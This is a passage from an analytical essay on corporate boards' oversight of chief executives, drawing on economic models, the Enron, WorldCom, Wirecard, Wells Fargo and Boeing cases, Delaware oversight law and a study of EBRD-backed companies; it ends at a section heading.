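The board in the first row is very well informed but very reluctant to act, while the board in the last row is quite willing to act but poorly informed. Both dismiss the 3% of chief executives with the worst signals, so if a researcher could see those signals and rank companies by them, the boards would look equally sensitive to performance. The researcher could tell them apart only by counting how many of the very weak chief executives each dismissed, which would require knowing the executives' true ability.

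Suppose the real cost of replacing a chief executive is 1. A researcher who believes the typical error is also 1 will infer that the board acts as if the cost were 1.33, and conclude that it is too loyal. If the typical error is actually 2, the same board is acting as if the cost were 0.84, and is slightly too quick to dismiss.

Taylor and Lyman deal with part of this problem by estimating both how fast boards learn and how costly they find dismissal. The variation in companies' profits helps show how noisy the evidence is, but this noise comes from bad luck in the results, not from concealment. In Taylor's model, the chief executive can't hide anything from the board. In Lyman's, the chief executive can distort what the board learns, but is tempted to make the company look worse, because a board with low expectations sets less demanding terms. This is similar to the sandbagging in Meng's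 model, while the chief executive in Inderst and Mueller's model does the opposite.

If chief executives hide bad news to keep their jobs, boards will dismiss fewer of them than these models predict from the evidence they assume directors have. The shortfall would then appear in the models as a high cost of firing. Some of what Taylor calls entrenchment, though his estimates can't show how much, could therefore be information-based entrenchment, in which directors would have acted if they had known more.

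Jenter and Lewellen examined chief executives' departures around three kinds of events that suddenly give a board new information: corporate misconduct, campaigns by activist shareholders and large sales of shares by institutional investors. Performance-induced turnover rose sharply around all three, while other departures did not. Around these events, a smaller decline in performance than usual was enough to end a chief executive's tenure.

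This would happen if the events gave directors information that management had kept from them. It would also happen if the directors already knew and acted only once outsiders were watching, because loyalty to the chief executive had become embarrassing. Jenter and Lewellen mention both possibilities. An activist campaign is especially hard to interpret, since the same letter to shareholders may contain both new facts about the company and a threat to replace the board.

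The two explanations predict different behaviour from a director who privately learns of a serious problem. A director who had been badly informed should soon start asking questions or push for a change, while a loyal one should do little until the problem becomes public. Testing this requires establishing what the directors knew and when, which outsiders can seldom do unless a company has failed badly enough for investigators to obtain its board papers and question its directors under oath.

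## What did the boards of Enron, WorldCom and Wirecard know?

The US energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, the US telephone company WorldCom in July 2002 and the German payments company Wirecard in June 2020. Each collapsed soon after the public learned that its accounts were false. Investigators questioned directors at all three companies and published much of the content of the two American companies' board papers. This evidence makes it possible to compare what the directors heard with what was happening, and to see what they did about it.

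### Enron: warnings in the board papers

Enron's board had 15 members in 2001, including a former accounting professor and a chartered accountant. It normally met five times a year, and a full session lasted one or two hours. The directors had regular contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not routinely meet without management. They could remember only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal. These details come from *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff interviewed 13 past and present directors and read the available minutes and presentations.

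In February 1999, Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the board's audit committee a one-page list of accounting issues, with ratings of high, medium or low risk. Every issue had at least one "high" rating. David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge, had written in his notes that many of Enron's practices "push limits". The committee never received those notes, but a lawyer for another Andersen partner said the auditors had used this language at the meeting. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the committee, did not recall it. He remembered hearing that the deals were complex, and that when directors asked the auditors for their view of them, "the usual expression was one of comfort".

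Andersen was facing criminal charges and would have wanted to show that it had warned the board at the meeting, while the directors were facing lawsuits and would have wanted to deny it. But the page of risk ratings doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

The directors also approved an obvious conflict of interest. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from companies that did business with Enron. In June 1999, the board waived this rule so that Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, could run LJM1, an investment partnership whose main business would be deals with Enron. They decided this at a special meeting held by telephone, without the usual review by the finance committee.

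LJM1's first deal concerned shares that Enron had bought for $10 million and that were now worth about $300 million. The partnership would protect Enron against a fall in their price at no cost and also pay Enron $50 million. This was like an insurer paying a customer to take out a policy, and it should have made the directors wonder what LJM1 was getting in return. They approved the deal with little debate, and waived the code for two more Fastow partnerships by the end of 2000.

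In an email, one of Andersen's accounting specialists called the idea of a venture run by Enron's finance chief "terrible from a business point of view" and asked why any director would approve it. David Duncan, who led Andersen's audit of Enron, agreed and replied that Andersen would accept the venture only if the board approved it. The directors later defended their decisions by noting that Andersen had accepted Enron's accounts every year. Because Andersen and the board each treated the other's approval as a check, having both gave Enron little more protection than having one.

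The board papers contained other warnings. In October 2000, the finance committee heard that about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets were held by affiliated companies outside its accounts. In April 2001, it learned that 64% of the assets in Enron's investment portfolio were "troubled" or performing below expectations. By August, the "troubled" share alone had risen from 10% to 45%. Another document that summer showed Enron's books overvalued its international assets by $2.3 billion. None of the directors the subcommittee interviewed could recall asking about the gap.

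All 13 directors denied failing in their duties. They said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and the company's lawyers. The Delaware rule that protects directors who rely on reports in good faith follows much the same reasoning. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, told the senators that directors could not be blamed for problems others had concealed from them. A lawyer for the board called the Senate report "very unfair", according to Time's *Enron's Board Games*.

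The subcommittee does accept that the directors were sometimes misinformed or misled. Andersen privately rated Enron a "maximum" risk, and 14 Andersen partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, but the directors could not recall Andersen objecting to any transaction. The board's own inquiry also criticized Andersen for not telling the directors about its concerns over controls on insider deals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The inquiry found that Fastow had made $30 million from the partnerships (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002).

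Enron's directors had let the finance chief do business with the company, and they could have asked what he was earning from it. They approved his partnerships on the understanding that there would be controls on the deals and on his pay, but did little to check that the controls worked. The claim that management misled the board is more convincing for the details of the deals than for the decision to allow them.

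William Powers, who chaired the inquiry, and Winokur, who sat on his committee, were both directors. *Report of the Special Investigation* (2002) still faulted the board, concluding in the passages that the subcommittee quotes that management was mainly responsible for the accounting abuses but that a more vigilant board could and should have prevented them or caught them earlier.

Enron's board never dismissed a chief executive. Jeffrey Skilling, who had succeeded Kenneth Lay earlier in 2001, suddenly resigned that August. The next day, an employee, Sherron Watkins, wrote to Lay that the departure would make people suspect improper accounting, but neither Lay nor the other directors took the departure as a reason to examine the company more closely. At a meeting in early October, the directors heard about an anonymous letter from an employee and an $800 million charge against earnings, but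 those interviewed said they had still left thinking that Enron was on track. Later that month, the press began to reveal the dealings with Fastow's partnerships, and Andersen reversed some of its earlier accounting advice. Enron was bankrupt within two months. Lay, who had stayed on as chair, resigned in 2002.

### WorldCom: a dismissal for another reason

WorldCom's directors were told much less of the truth. The main account is Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers's *Report of Investigation* (2003). The three joined the board after the events and had no ties to the people involved, but they could not interview the chief executive Bernard Ebbers, the finance chief Scott Sullivan or anyone from Andersen, which was also WorldCom's auditor.

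WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to carry calls and data. Accounting rules required it to deduct these fees from profit immediately. From early 2001, Sullivan had his staff record part of them as capital spending, as if WorldCom had bought equipment that would last for years. In the last quarter of 2001, this turned a pre-tax loss of $440 million into a reported profit of $401 million. These and other false or unsupported entries since 1999 came to more than $9 billion.

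The false entries also changed what the directors saw of WorldCom's investment. They had told management to cut capital spending, and Sullivan's slides showed it falling:

| Quarter | Capital spending shown to the board ($ million) | Actual capital spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2001 | 2,235 | 1,691 |
| Second quarter of 2001 | 2,033 | 1,473 |
| Third quarter of 2001 | 1,786 | 1,044 |
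| Fourth quarter of 2001 | 1,785 | 944 |
| First quarter of 2002 | about 1,250 | 462 |

Between the end of 2000 and the end of 2001, WorldCom's reported capital spending fell by 26% and its actual spending by 61%. A director who had talked to the people making the cuts might have noticed that the slides shown to the board understated them. But the outside directors rarely met employees below the top executives, and even some operating staff who knew how deep the cuts were did not suspect fraud. Beresford and colleagues conclude that the board's information was "both false and plausible".

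The most suspicious figure was the ratio of line costs to revenue, which stayed at about 42% every quarter during an industry slump. The true ratio was usually above 50%. Andersen took the lack of variation as a good sign. It had privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, and management had refused it access to the main computerized ledger. There is no evidence that Andersen told the audit committee either fact. Its 2001 report on WorldCom's controls rated every process as effective. The audit committee, which usually met for about an hour three to five times a year, took this to mean that there were no problems.

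Many people in the finance and accounting departments knew or suspected that the entries were wrong, but they expected to lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. They might have complained to the internal auditors, but those auditors reported largely to Sullivan.

The directors did know about another serious problem. From September 2000, WorldCom lent Ebbers money and guaranteed his debts, eventually for about $408 million, so that he could repay his banks without selling his WorldCom shares. The compensation committee learned that he was using some of the money for his yacht company and rice farms, and allowed it. Two directors, Stiles Kellett and Max Bobbitt, thought Ebbers lied outright at one board meeting about who had proposed the loans. Kellett kept quiet, and Bobbitt backed Ebbers up to spare him embarrassment. Unlike the silent directors in Warther's model, these two had the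 same doubts, but they still didn't tell the rest of the board about them.

The board finally acted in April 2002, after Ebbers had stalled for weeks over pledging other assets as security for the loans. On 26 April, the directors who were not company officers met in person without management for the first time, and those present voted unanimously to ask for his resignation. They also thought that he had no strategy, had lost investors' confidence and was getting on badly with other senior executives. Three days later he signed a separation agreement that gave him five years to repay the loans and $1.5 million a year for life. There is no sign that the directors got any bad news about the accounts in return, although they would have in Inderst and Mueller's model.

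WorldCom's directors seem to have been unaware of the fraud when Ebbers left. One member of the audit committee bought a large number of WorldCom shares the day after Ebbers officially resigned, which someone who knew the profits were false would be unlikely to do.

The dismissal also left Sullivan, the board's main source of figures, in place. On 23 May, nearly four weeks after Ebbers had gone, the directors saw another inflated figure for capital spending. The chief operating officer had prepared charts for that meeting with a separate category for about $2.3 billion of "corporate" spending, which contained the false entries. A director who saw the category might have asked what it was, but the chief operating officer removed it at Sullivan's request.

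Meanwhile, the internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, were reviewing capital spending, although Sullivan tried to discourage them. WorldCom's controller eventually admitted to them that he could not justify the entries. Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, supported the auditors, and the committee gave Sullivan a chance to explain the accounting. When he could not satisfy the new outside auditors, the board dismissed him immediately, and WorldCom publicly disclosed the entries on 25 June.

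Removing Ebbers may have made this easier, but the timing doesn't prove it. The internal auditors had started to look at financial questions before he left, WorldCom had just replaced Andersen, and the Enron scandal had made people more alert. It is also unclear how much the board would have learned about Ebbers himself. There is clear evidence that he knew of tricks to inflate revenue, but on the line costs, Beresford and colleagues had only Sullivan's claim that Ebbers had known.

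### Wirecard: what an outside audit could establish

Wirecard's two-tier board separated the supervisors from the chief executive, Markus Braun, but did not give them their own source of information. Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from partner companies that processed payments for it abroad. Wirecard said trustees were holding large sums from this business in bank accounts in Asia. To check this, the supervisory board needed evidence from the partners, the trustees and the banks.

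The *Financial Times* published a series of reports accusing Wirecard of accounting fraud in several countries. Management denied the accusations and sued the newspaper. In October 2019, the supervisory board commissioned a special investigation from KPMG, an accounting firm that was not Wirecard's regular auditor. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) covered Wirecard's partner business, trust accounts, lending, and operations in India and Singapore.

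After six months, KPMG could not establish whether Wirecard's partner transactions from 2016 to 2018 had taken place. Original documents such as bank records were missing, and the partners who held the information had not cooperated, according to the NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*. Wirecard supplied some documents months late and others not at all, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. KPMG also asked management to declare that it had provided everything relevant. The journalist Geoffrey Smith reported that management had not done so by the end of the investigation.

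Wirecard's management told investors about the results of KPMG's special investigation first. In *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), Wirecard announced that there was no incriminating evidence of false accounts and no finding that would require changes to its accounts. A few days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard argued that its revenue from partners had been verified to the standard of an ordinary audit, citing contracts, invoices and letters in which partners and trustees confirmed their balances.

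Failing to find proof of fraud is different from finding that the business was real, and original bank records were better evidence than confirmation letters for telling which was true. Suppose the supervisors thought there was a 10% chance that the partner business was fake. Confirmation letters should hardly change that estimate, because an honest company would almost always have them and so would a competent forger. Original bank records are harder to fake if an investigator gets them directly from the bank. If a real business would fail to produce them one time in ten, and a fake one always would, their absence raises the chance of fraud from 10% to 53%.

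The supervisors may have thought that real partners might also refuse to open their books to a stranger. If real partners would refuse half the time, the same missing records would raise the chance of fraud only to 18%. The supervisors also needed good cause under German law to dismiss Braun, and a court might not have accepted a lack of proof that the business was real. They left him in office, although they could have argued that withholding documents from their own investigator was itself a gross breach of duty.

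Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, was still auditing the 2019 accounts when, in June 2020, two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing Wirecard's money in their accounts were fake. EY refused to approve the accounts, and Braun resigned the next day, 19 June, in agreement with the supervisory board. Less than a week later, the company filed for insolvency, after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in trust accounts in the Philippines probably didn't exist. Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany's Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021) reports that a nine-month parliamentary inquiry put much of the blame on EY and the finance minister. By then, prosecutors were investigating Braun on suspicion of fraud.

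The KPMG investigation did more than the company's announcements suggested, although it did not uncover the fraud. Less than eight weeks before the banks settled the question, it showed the supervisory board and the public that a large part of the business rested on documents nobody independent had been able to check. The investigation would have been more useful if the board had decided in advance what to do if management missed a deadline for delivering the bank records. Without such a deadline, a chief executive can answer each request by promising more documents.

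### Uninformed, loyal or too easily reassured

A board can be both badly informed and too loyal to its chief executive. WorldCom's directors had false information about the accounts, and they dismissed the finance chief immediately when they learned the truth. But they knew for 19 months that the company was lending Ebbers huge sums, and did very little about it. Stricter directors would probably have stopped the loans. They would still have seen false slides on capital spending, although they might have spent more than a few hours a year asking about them.

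Enron's directors had a great deal of accurate information and respected the managers, but many also seem to have believed that an auditor's approval made a risky practice acceptable. More information of the same kind might not have changed their minds. They needed someone with no stake in the deals to tell them plainly what the risk ratings meant. A governance expert testified to the Senate that the warnings might have justified bringing in a third party to review the accounting.

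The WorldCom case also shows that dismissals can be a misleading measure of how well boards monitor. Ebbers's exit would look like a success in a database, since the board removed a chief executive after the company had done badly. The directors had sensible reasons for removing him, but they had missed the most important one, the false accounts. Their long deference to Ebbers also failed to get them the candor that Adams and Ferreira hope a chief executive will show a friendly board, since advice is of little use to someone who is hiding false accounts.

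These cases do not show how often boards fail, because the companies are famous for having failed. If an audit committee in 1999 had read a page of "high" ratings and told management to change its accounting, the company might have had an uneventful year, and the Senate would have had no reason to request the committee's minutes.

Hindsight also makes warnings look more reliable than they were, because investigations of failed companies can't show how often the same warnings appear at sound ones. Andersen gave its "maximum" risk rating to both Enron and WorldCom, but it may have given the same rating to many clients whose accounts were sound. If it did, a director who had been told of the rating would have had good reason to ask questions but much less reason to dismiss anyone.

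## Why did warnings not reach the boards of Wells Fargo and Boeing?

People inside the bank Wells Fargo and the aircraft maker Boeing knew about serious problems, but the directors either were not told or received the facts in a form that made the problems look minor. This differed from WorldCom, where directors saw false figures, and from Enron, where they saw accurate figures but were not alarmed enough. Wells Fargo and Boeing both survived, but they lost their chief executives, in October 2016 and December 2019 respectively, only after outsiders had made the problems public.

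### Wells Fargo: how a number left the board papers

Wells Fargo's branch staff had to meet sales targets for accounts and cards. The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, often set targets that it expected only half its regions to reach. It ranked its districts daily and raised the daily targets every January. Some employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

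Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) gives the most detailed account of what its board heard. Four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

The bank had plenty of evidence of trouble. The share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. People leave accounts empty for many reasons, but the steady fall suggested that staff were selling unwanted accounts. The bank's internal investigators also counted 1,229 Community Bank employees in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014 who had been dismissed or resigned over sales misconduct.

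Carrie Tolstedt, who ran Wells Fargo's Community Bank, tightly controlled information about its sales practices. Michael Loughlin, Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, relied for information about the division on its risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, who worked for Tolstedt. When Tolstedt learned that one of her executives had talked to Loughlin about sales pressure, she told the executive to stop. Other departments had pieces of the evidence but didn't put them together. Human resources had no way to combine its records on sales misconduct, and the lawyers dealt with each case separately. The internal auditors tested whether the bank's controls caught offenders, but didn't ask why there were so many.

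Some hints reached the audit committee of Wells Fargo's board, whose papers had mentioned the "gaming" of sales targets since at least 2002. But the references were scattered through quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, alongside items on embezzlement and expense fraud, and management didn't mark them as important.

In December 2013, the *Los Angeles Times* published an article about improper sales at local Wells Fargo branches. Two months later, management listed sales practices as a "high" risk for the first time. It lowered the rating to "medium" after a year because it thought the situation was improving. In May 2015, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the board's risk committee asked for a full explanation, including how many employees had lost their jobs.

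John Stumpf, the chief executive and chair, told the people drafting the presentation to include that number. Their next draft put it at about 1% of employees in the regional bank in each of the two previous years. A lawyer asked what the figure was based on, and the group deleted it during a conference call. Everyone from the call who spoke to the investigators said they could not remember why. The directors' report concludes from emails that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's backing, most likely called the figure unreliable, although the head of internal investigations had defended it.

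At the meeting on 19 May, the risk committee heard that 230 employees had lost their jobs as a result of a single investigation that had started in Southern California. This was only about 9% of the division's total of 2,522 for 2013 and 2014. The investigation had also set a very high threshold for suspicion. Some employees changed customers' phone numbers to stop the bank's quality surveys from reaching them, and the bank looked for possible offenders only among those who had done this 50 times in three months.

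Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the committee, objected strongly to that threshold, and his colleagues were unhappy with the whole presentation. The members still left believing that the total was between 200 and 300, mostly in Southern California. They had asked the right question, but the answer, though correct, addressed a narrower one, which made the gap harder to notice than if they had received no answer.

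A year later, in May 2016, the audit committee received accurate totals of 1,327 for 2014 and 960 for 2015. The directors' report says the board learned only from the settlements with regulators on 8 September 2016 that about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs since 2011. The board may not have known the exact figure before then, but the audit committee had good reason to know the rough scale four months earlier, because the two totals from May added up to 2,287, about ten times the earlier figure of 230.

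### What Stumpf thought 1% meant

Inderst and Mueller's model, in which a chief executive hides bad news to keep the job, fits Stumpf poorly. By late 2013 he knew that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year, or 1% of its staff, for sales misconduct. He took the figure as good news, reasoning that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly, so he doesn't seem to have looked into it further.

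This would follow only if the bank caught every offender:

share of employees breaking the rules = share dismissed / share of offenders caught

If Wells Fargo caught one offender in five, a dismissal rate of 1% would mean that 5% of employees had broken the rules, or 20% if it caught only one in twenty. Nobody knows the true detection rate, but the bank's threshold of 50 altered phone numbers suggests that it was low.

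Severance pay would not have helped Wells Fargo's board, because Stumpf didn't think he had any bad news to reveal. He wanted the directors to have the figure that his subordinates deleted. The board's power to dismiss him gave those subordinates little reason to be candid, since their careers depended much more on Tolstedt.

### How Stumpf came to leave

Better information would have solved only part of the board's problem, because the directors were slow to act on what they did know. In December 2015, Hernandez and the lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, told Stumpf over dinner that Tolstedt could no longer lead the Community Bank effectively. Stumpf, who had called her the "best banker in America", left the decision to his new chief operating officer, Tim Sloan, who asked for six months to assess her.

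Hernandez already believed that Tolstedt was deliberately misleading the board, but in February 2016 the directors who set executive pay accepted Stumpf's argument that she should be treated like the rest of his team. Tolstedt stopped running the division at the end of July and was due to retire in December.

The board acted much faster once the settlements were public. Within 17 days, the directors had cancelled about $19 million of Tolstedt's unvested share awards, and Stumpf had agreed to give up about $41 million of his. He resigned on 12 October, less than five weeks after the settlements. The directors, customers, Congress and the press had all just learned the full number of dismissals. As with the departures Jenter and Lewellen studied, the timing does not show whether the directors acted on new information or under public pressure.

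The directors' report is also a board's account of its own conduct. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such investigations only nominally independent. It notes that ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had recommended voting against all four directors who led the Wells Fargo investigation. ISS opposed 12 of the bank's 15 directors in total, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Bloxham (2017) complained in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report mostly ignored the board's central role in the scandal.

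The report does say that the directors should have demanded more detailed plans from management and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. It lacks Tolstedt's account because she declined to be interviewed, but her later guilty plea supports what it says about the deleted number. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, in connection with a May 2015 memo on sales practices that left out how many employees had lost their jobs. Stumpf had accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty in a 2020 settlement with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator.

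### Boeing: a board without regular safety reports

Wells Fargo's directors received regular reports on risk, but the reports left out an important number. Stockholders who later sued Boeing's directors alleged that the board received no regular reports on aircraft safety.

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

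In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the stockholders' case to go ahead. According to The D&O Diary's *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she held that they had adequately alleged that the board had set up no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warnings between the two crashes.

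At that stage of a case, the judge has to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling describes what the stockholders claimed rather than what a court found. In their account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors did not regularly set aside time to discuss it. Management had no instructions to bring safety problems to the board. It reported on safety when it chose to, and its reports were mostly favorable. Employees' safety complaints reached management but not the board.

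After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the 737 MAX was safe. The board held its first call about the crash almost four weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. The directors later put off an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs. They were relying on Muilenburg, whose decisions they most needed to check, and according to the stockholders they hardly questioned him until the second crash.

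The board kept Muilenburg as chief executive for nine months after regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. It took away his position as chair in October and dismissed him as chief executive on 23 December. Missing information could explain why the directors did so little in the five months before the grounding, but it explains much less of the following nine, when newspapers, regulators and Congress were all examining the aircraft in public. The directors may have been too loyal to Muilenburg, or they may have thought that replacing him would make it harder to get the planes flying again.

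No court tested the stockholders' version of events at trial. The directors responded to the ruling in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, where they said that the judge had worked from a "partial record" and that the full record would support them. Two months after the ruling, the parties agreed on a settlement that paid Boeing $237.5 million and changed how its board oversaw safety.

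### The duty to keep informed

The Boeing suit relied on a duty named after a 1996 Delaware decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid heavily to settle charges over payments to doctors. The court said directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them the information they need. This limits the protection directors get from relying on management's reports, because they can't rely on reports they never arranged to receive.

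In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to breach the duty. Directors can utterly fail to put any reporting system in place, or they can have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of problems that need their attention. In either case, directors breach the duty only if they know they are failing to do their job.

This makes the duty one of loyalty. Many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but a charter cannot protect them from paying damages for disloyalty. Stockholders therefore have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that they did a poor job.

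Few oversight claims against directors succeeded until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell's ice cream. The company had staff and procedures for food safety, but according to the complaint, its board had no food-safety committee, did not discuss the subject regularly and did not require management to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that the courts treated food safety as "mission critical" for Blue Bell and later applied the same reasoning to a drug developer, an auto-parts company and then Boeing.

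These cases are still hard to win, partly because the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Stockholders can take over the claim only if they show that too many directors cannot decide impartially, for instance because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Stockholders have to show this at the start of the case with specific facts, which usually come from board papers and minutes that the company has handed over, so a conversation that nobody wrote down is of little use to them.

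### Must officers report what they know?

In these cases the warnings mostly stopped with executives, but the 2021 Boeing ruling allowed a claim against the directors and not against the officers. In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court said that officers must report red flags to their superiors or to the board. Most officers have this duty within their own area of responsibility, while a chief executive has it for the whole company.

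On its face, this rule covers people in Russ Anderson's position, whose job was to watch for the problem the board was asking about. But an officer, like a director, breaches the duty only by acting in bad faith. An officer who left out a figure because she sincerely thought it unreliable might have a defence, even if she was wrong.

The duty is also hard to enforce, because the board usually decides whether to sue an officer. If the officer has hidden something successfully, the directors don't know they have a reason to sue. If it comes out later, they may be reluctant to start a case that would reveal how little they had asked. The duty probably matters more as a warning that a company's lawyer can give an executive who is thinking of deleting a number.

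### More reports and another accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet above Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Workers at Boeing had removed four bolts to repair some nearby rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the work afterwards.

By the time stockholders sued again, Boeing's board was much better informed. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, describes a board that discussed aircraft safety at every meeting and had a specialist safety committee that met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The stockholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports that the directors had received, and argued that nearly all of these reports were red flags.

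In August 2026, Zurn dismissed the case, again taking the stockholders' allegations as true. She reasoned that a red flag must warn of lawbreaking or a serious disaster so clearly that ignoring it implies bad faith, and must concern the kind of misconduct that caused the harm. Many of the reports covered ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others covered debris left in aircraft or poor control of tools, which the stockholders had not linked to the missing bolts. Zurn also rejected a claim that the board had knowingly set production targets too high to meet safely, since Boeing had delayed its targets several times. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concludes that bad faith remains hard to plead even after a major accident.

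Delaware courts ruled similarly in two other cases in 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit against the directors of the shoe company Skechers. The Court of Chancery found that stockholders of the drug company Corcept Therapeutics had not identified warnings that should have alerted its directors to an illegal scheme.

The directors' lawyers in the Boeing case argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn quoted them with approval. She worried that directors would be punished for asking for thorough reports. Her concern is a good reason not to treat every mention of a risk as a warning. But the same rule lets managers easily neutralize a warning by including a plan to fix the problem.

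One problem reported to Boeing's directors was that workers sometimes wrongly "stamped" a manufacturing step as complete. Reports in 2022 and 2023 listed new training, better tools and studies of the causes. According to the 2023 report, violations had held steady since 2021 and the work had not yet produced much improvement. In Zurn's view, management was gradually dealing with the risk. A more demanding director might have decided after the third year that the plan wasn't working, but failing to do so falls well short of bad faith.

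The reports also mentioned that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. According to a plea agreement that Boeing later reached with prosecutors, which a federal court rejected, the agency had taken numerous actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removing parts, and an unrecorded removal led to the blowout. But the stockholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about, so Zurn did not count them as red flags. A director could have found out by asking, but under this reading of the law, the fact that the directors apparently did not know helped protect them from liability.

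Critics of the duty argue that it mainly produces paperwork, and some lawyers' advice supports them. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reminds boards to oversee safety and adds that documenting this in a form they can show to stockholders is perhaps even more important for litigation. A board that follows such advice may collect many reports that protect it in court but that few directors read closely.

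Defenders reply that directors have to ask for reports before they can learn from them. Zurn quotes an earlier description of the duty as a "prod" towards greater care. Boeing's board had no regular safety reports, if the first group of stockholders was right, but later discussed safety at every meeting. The legal duty doesn't fully explain the change, because two fatal crashes and a criminal case would have changed most boards anyway. But regular reports let directors see whether a problem is getting better, as the flat stamping figures show, and notice when a figure they receive every quarter is missing.

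The defenders seem to be right that the duty to have a reporting system is useful for boards that would otherwise receive no reports. It helps much less with a board like Wells Fargo's, which already had a risk committee, regular reports and directors who asked for the right number, because it doesn't require the reports to come from anyone other than management.

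## Which sources outside the chief executive's control help boards?

When Wells Fargo's risk committee asked how many employees had lost their jobs, management chose which number to give it. The committee might have learned the right number from an independent channel, a source of information that reaches directors without passing through the chief executive. Researchers rarely see what directors learn from such channels. The best evidence of how useful that knowledge is comes from companies in formerly communist countries, where investors recorded what directors thought of their chief executives.

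### What directors thought of their chief executives

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a public bank that supports the move to market economies, invested in 43 private equity funds. The funds bought stakes in companies, took seats on their boards and hoped to sell at a profit a few years later. *Monitoring Managers* (Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, 2012) studied all 473 companies, in 19 countries, that these funds invested in between 1993 and 2005. It followed each company until the fund sold it or wrote it off, or until the end of 2010.

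EBRD staff wrote a confidential report on each company twice a year. They read its accounts and the funds' notes from board meetings, interviewed fund managers and chief executives, and visited the company. The reports therefore show roughly what the directors knew, and whether a chief executive who left had resigned or been fired.

For hard information, Cornelli and colleagues scored each year's results from 1 (far below) to 5 (far above) against the budget that the board and the chief executive had agreed. For soft information, they recorded whether the directors thought the chief executive was incompetent or a poor match for the company, whether they blamed a particular decision for poor results, and whether they blamed bad luck, such as a warehouse fire.

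Directors' judgments of chief executives often did not match the companies' budget results. In 46% of the cases where directors first called a chief executive incompetent, the company had met or beaten its budget the year before. After 89% of missed budgets, the directors did not go on to call the chief executive incompetent. A researcher with only the accounts would often have been wrong about which chief executives the directors considered incompetent.

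Soft information also mattered more than results for dismissal. Boards fired 6.8% of chief executives a year on average. If the directors had called a chief executive incompetent, the probability of dismissal in the next year rose by 30.6 percentage points. A one-point fall in results, for instance from meeting the budget to missing it, raised the probability by 8.5 percentage points. Boards did not fire chief executives for bad luck or honest mistakes, such as a currency hedge that went wrong. Instead, they tended to hire more managers to help. By contrast, the listed US companies that Jenter and Kanaan studied dismissed more chief executives when the whole industry did badly.

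Directors complained of incompetence about as often before they had the legal power to dismiss anyone as afterwards, which suggests they weren't just justifying dismissals they had already decided on. Their opinions also helped to predict results. At an otherwise average company, keeping a chief executive whom the board thought incompetent cut the estimated chance of a sale or stock market flotation within about two years from 41% to 25%.

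### What changed when boards could act

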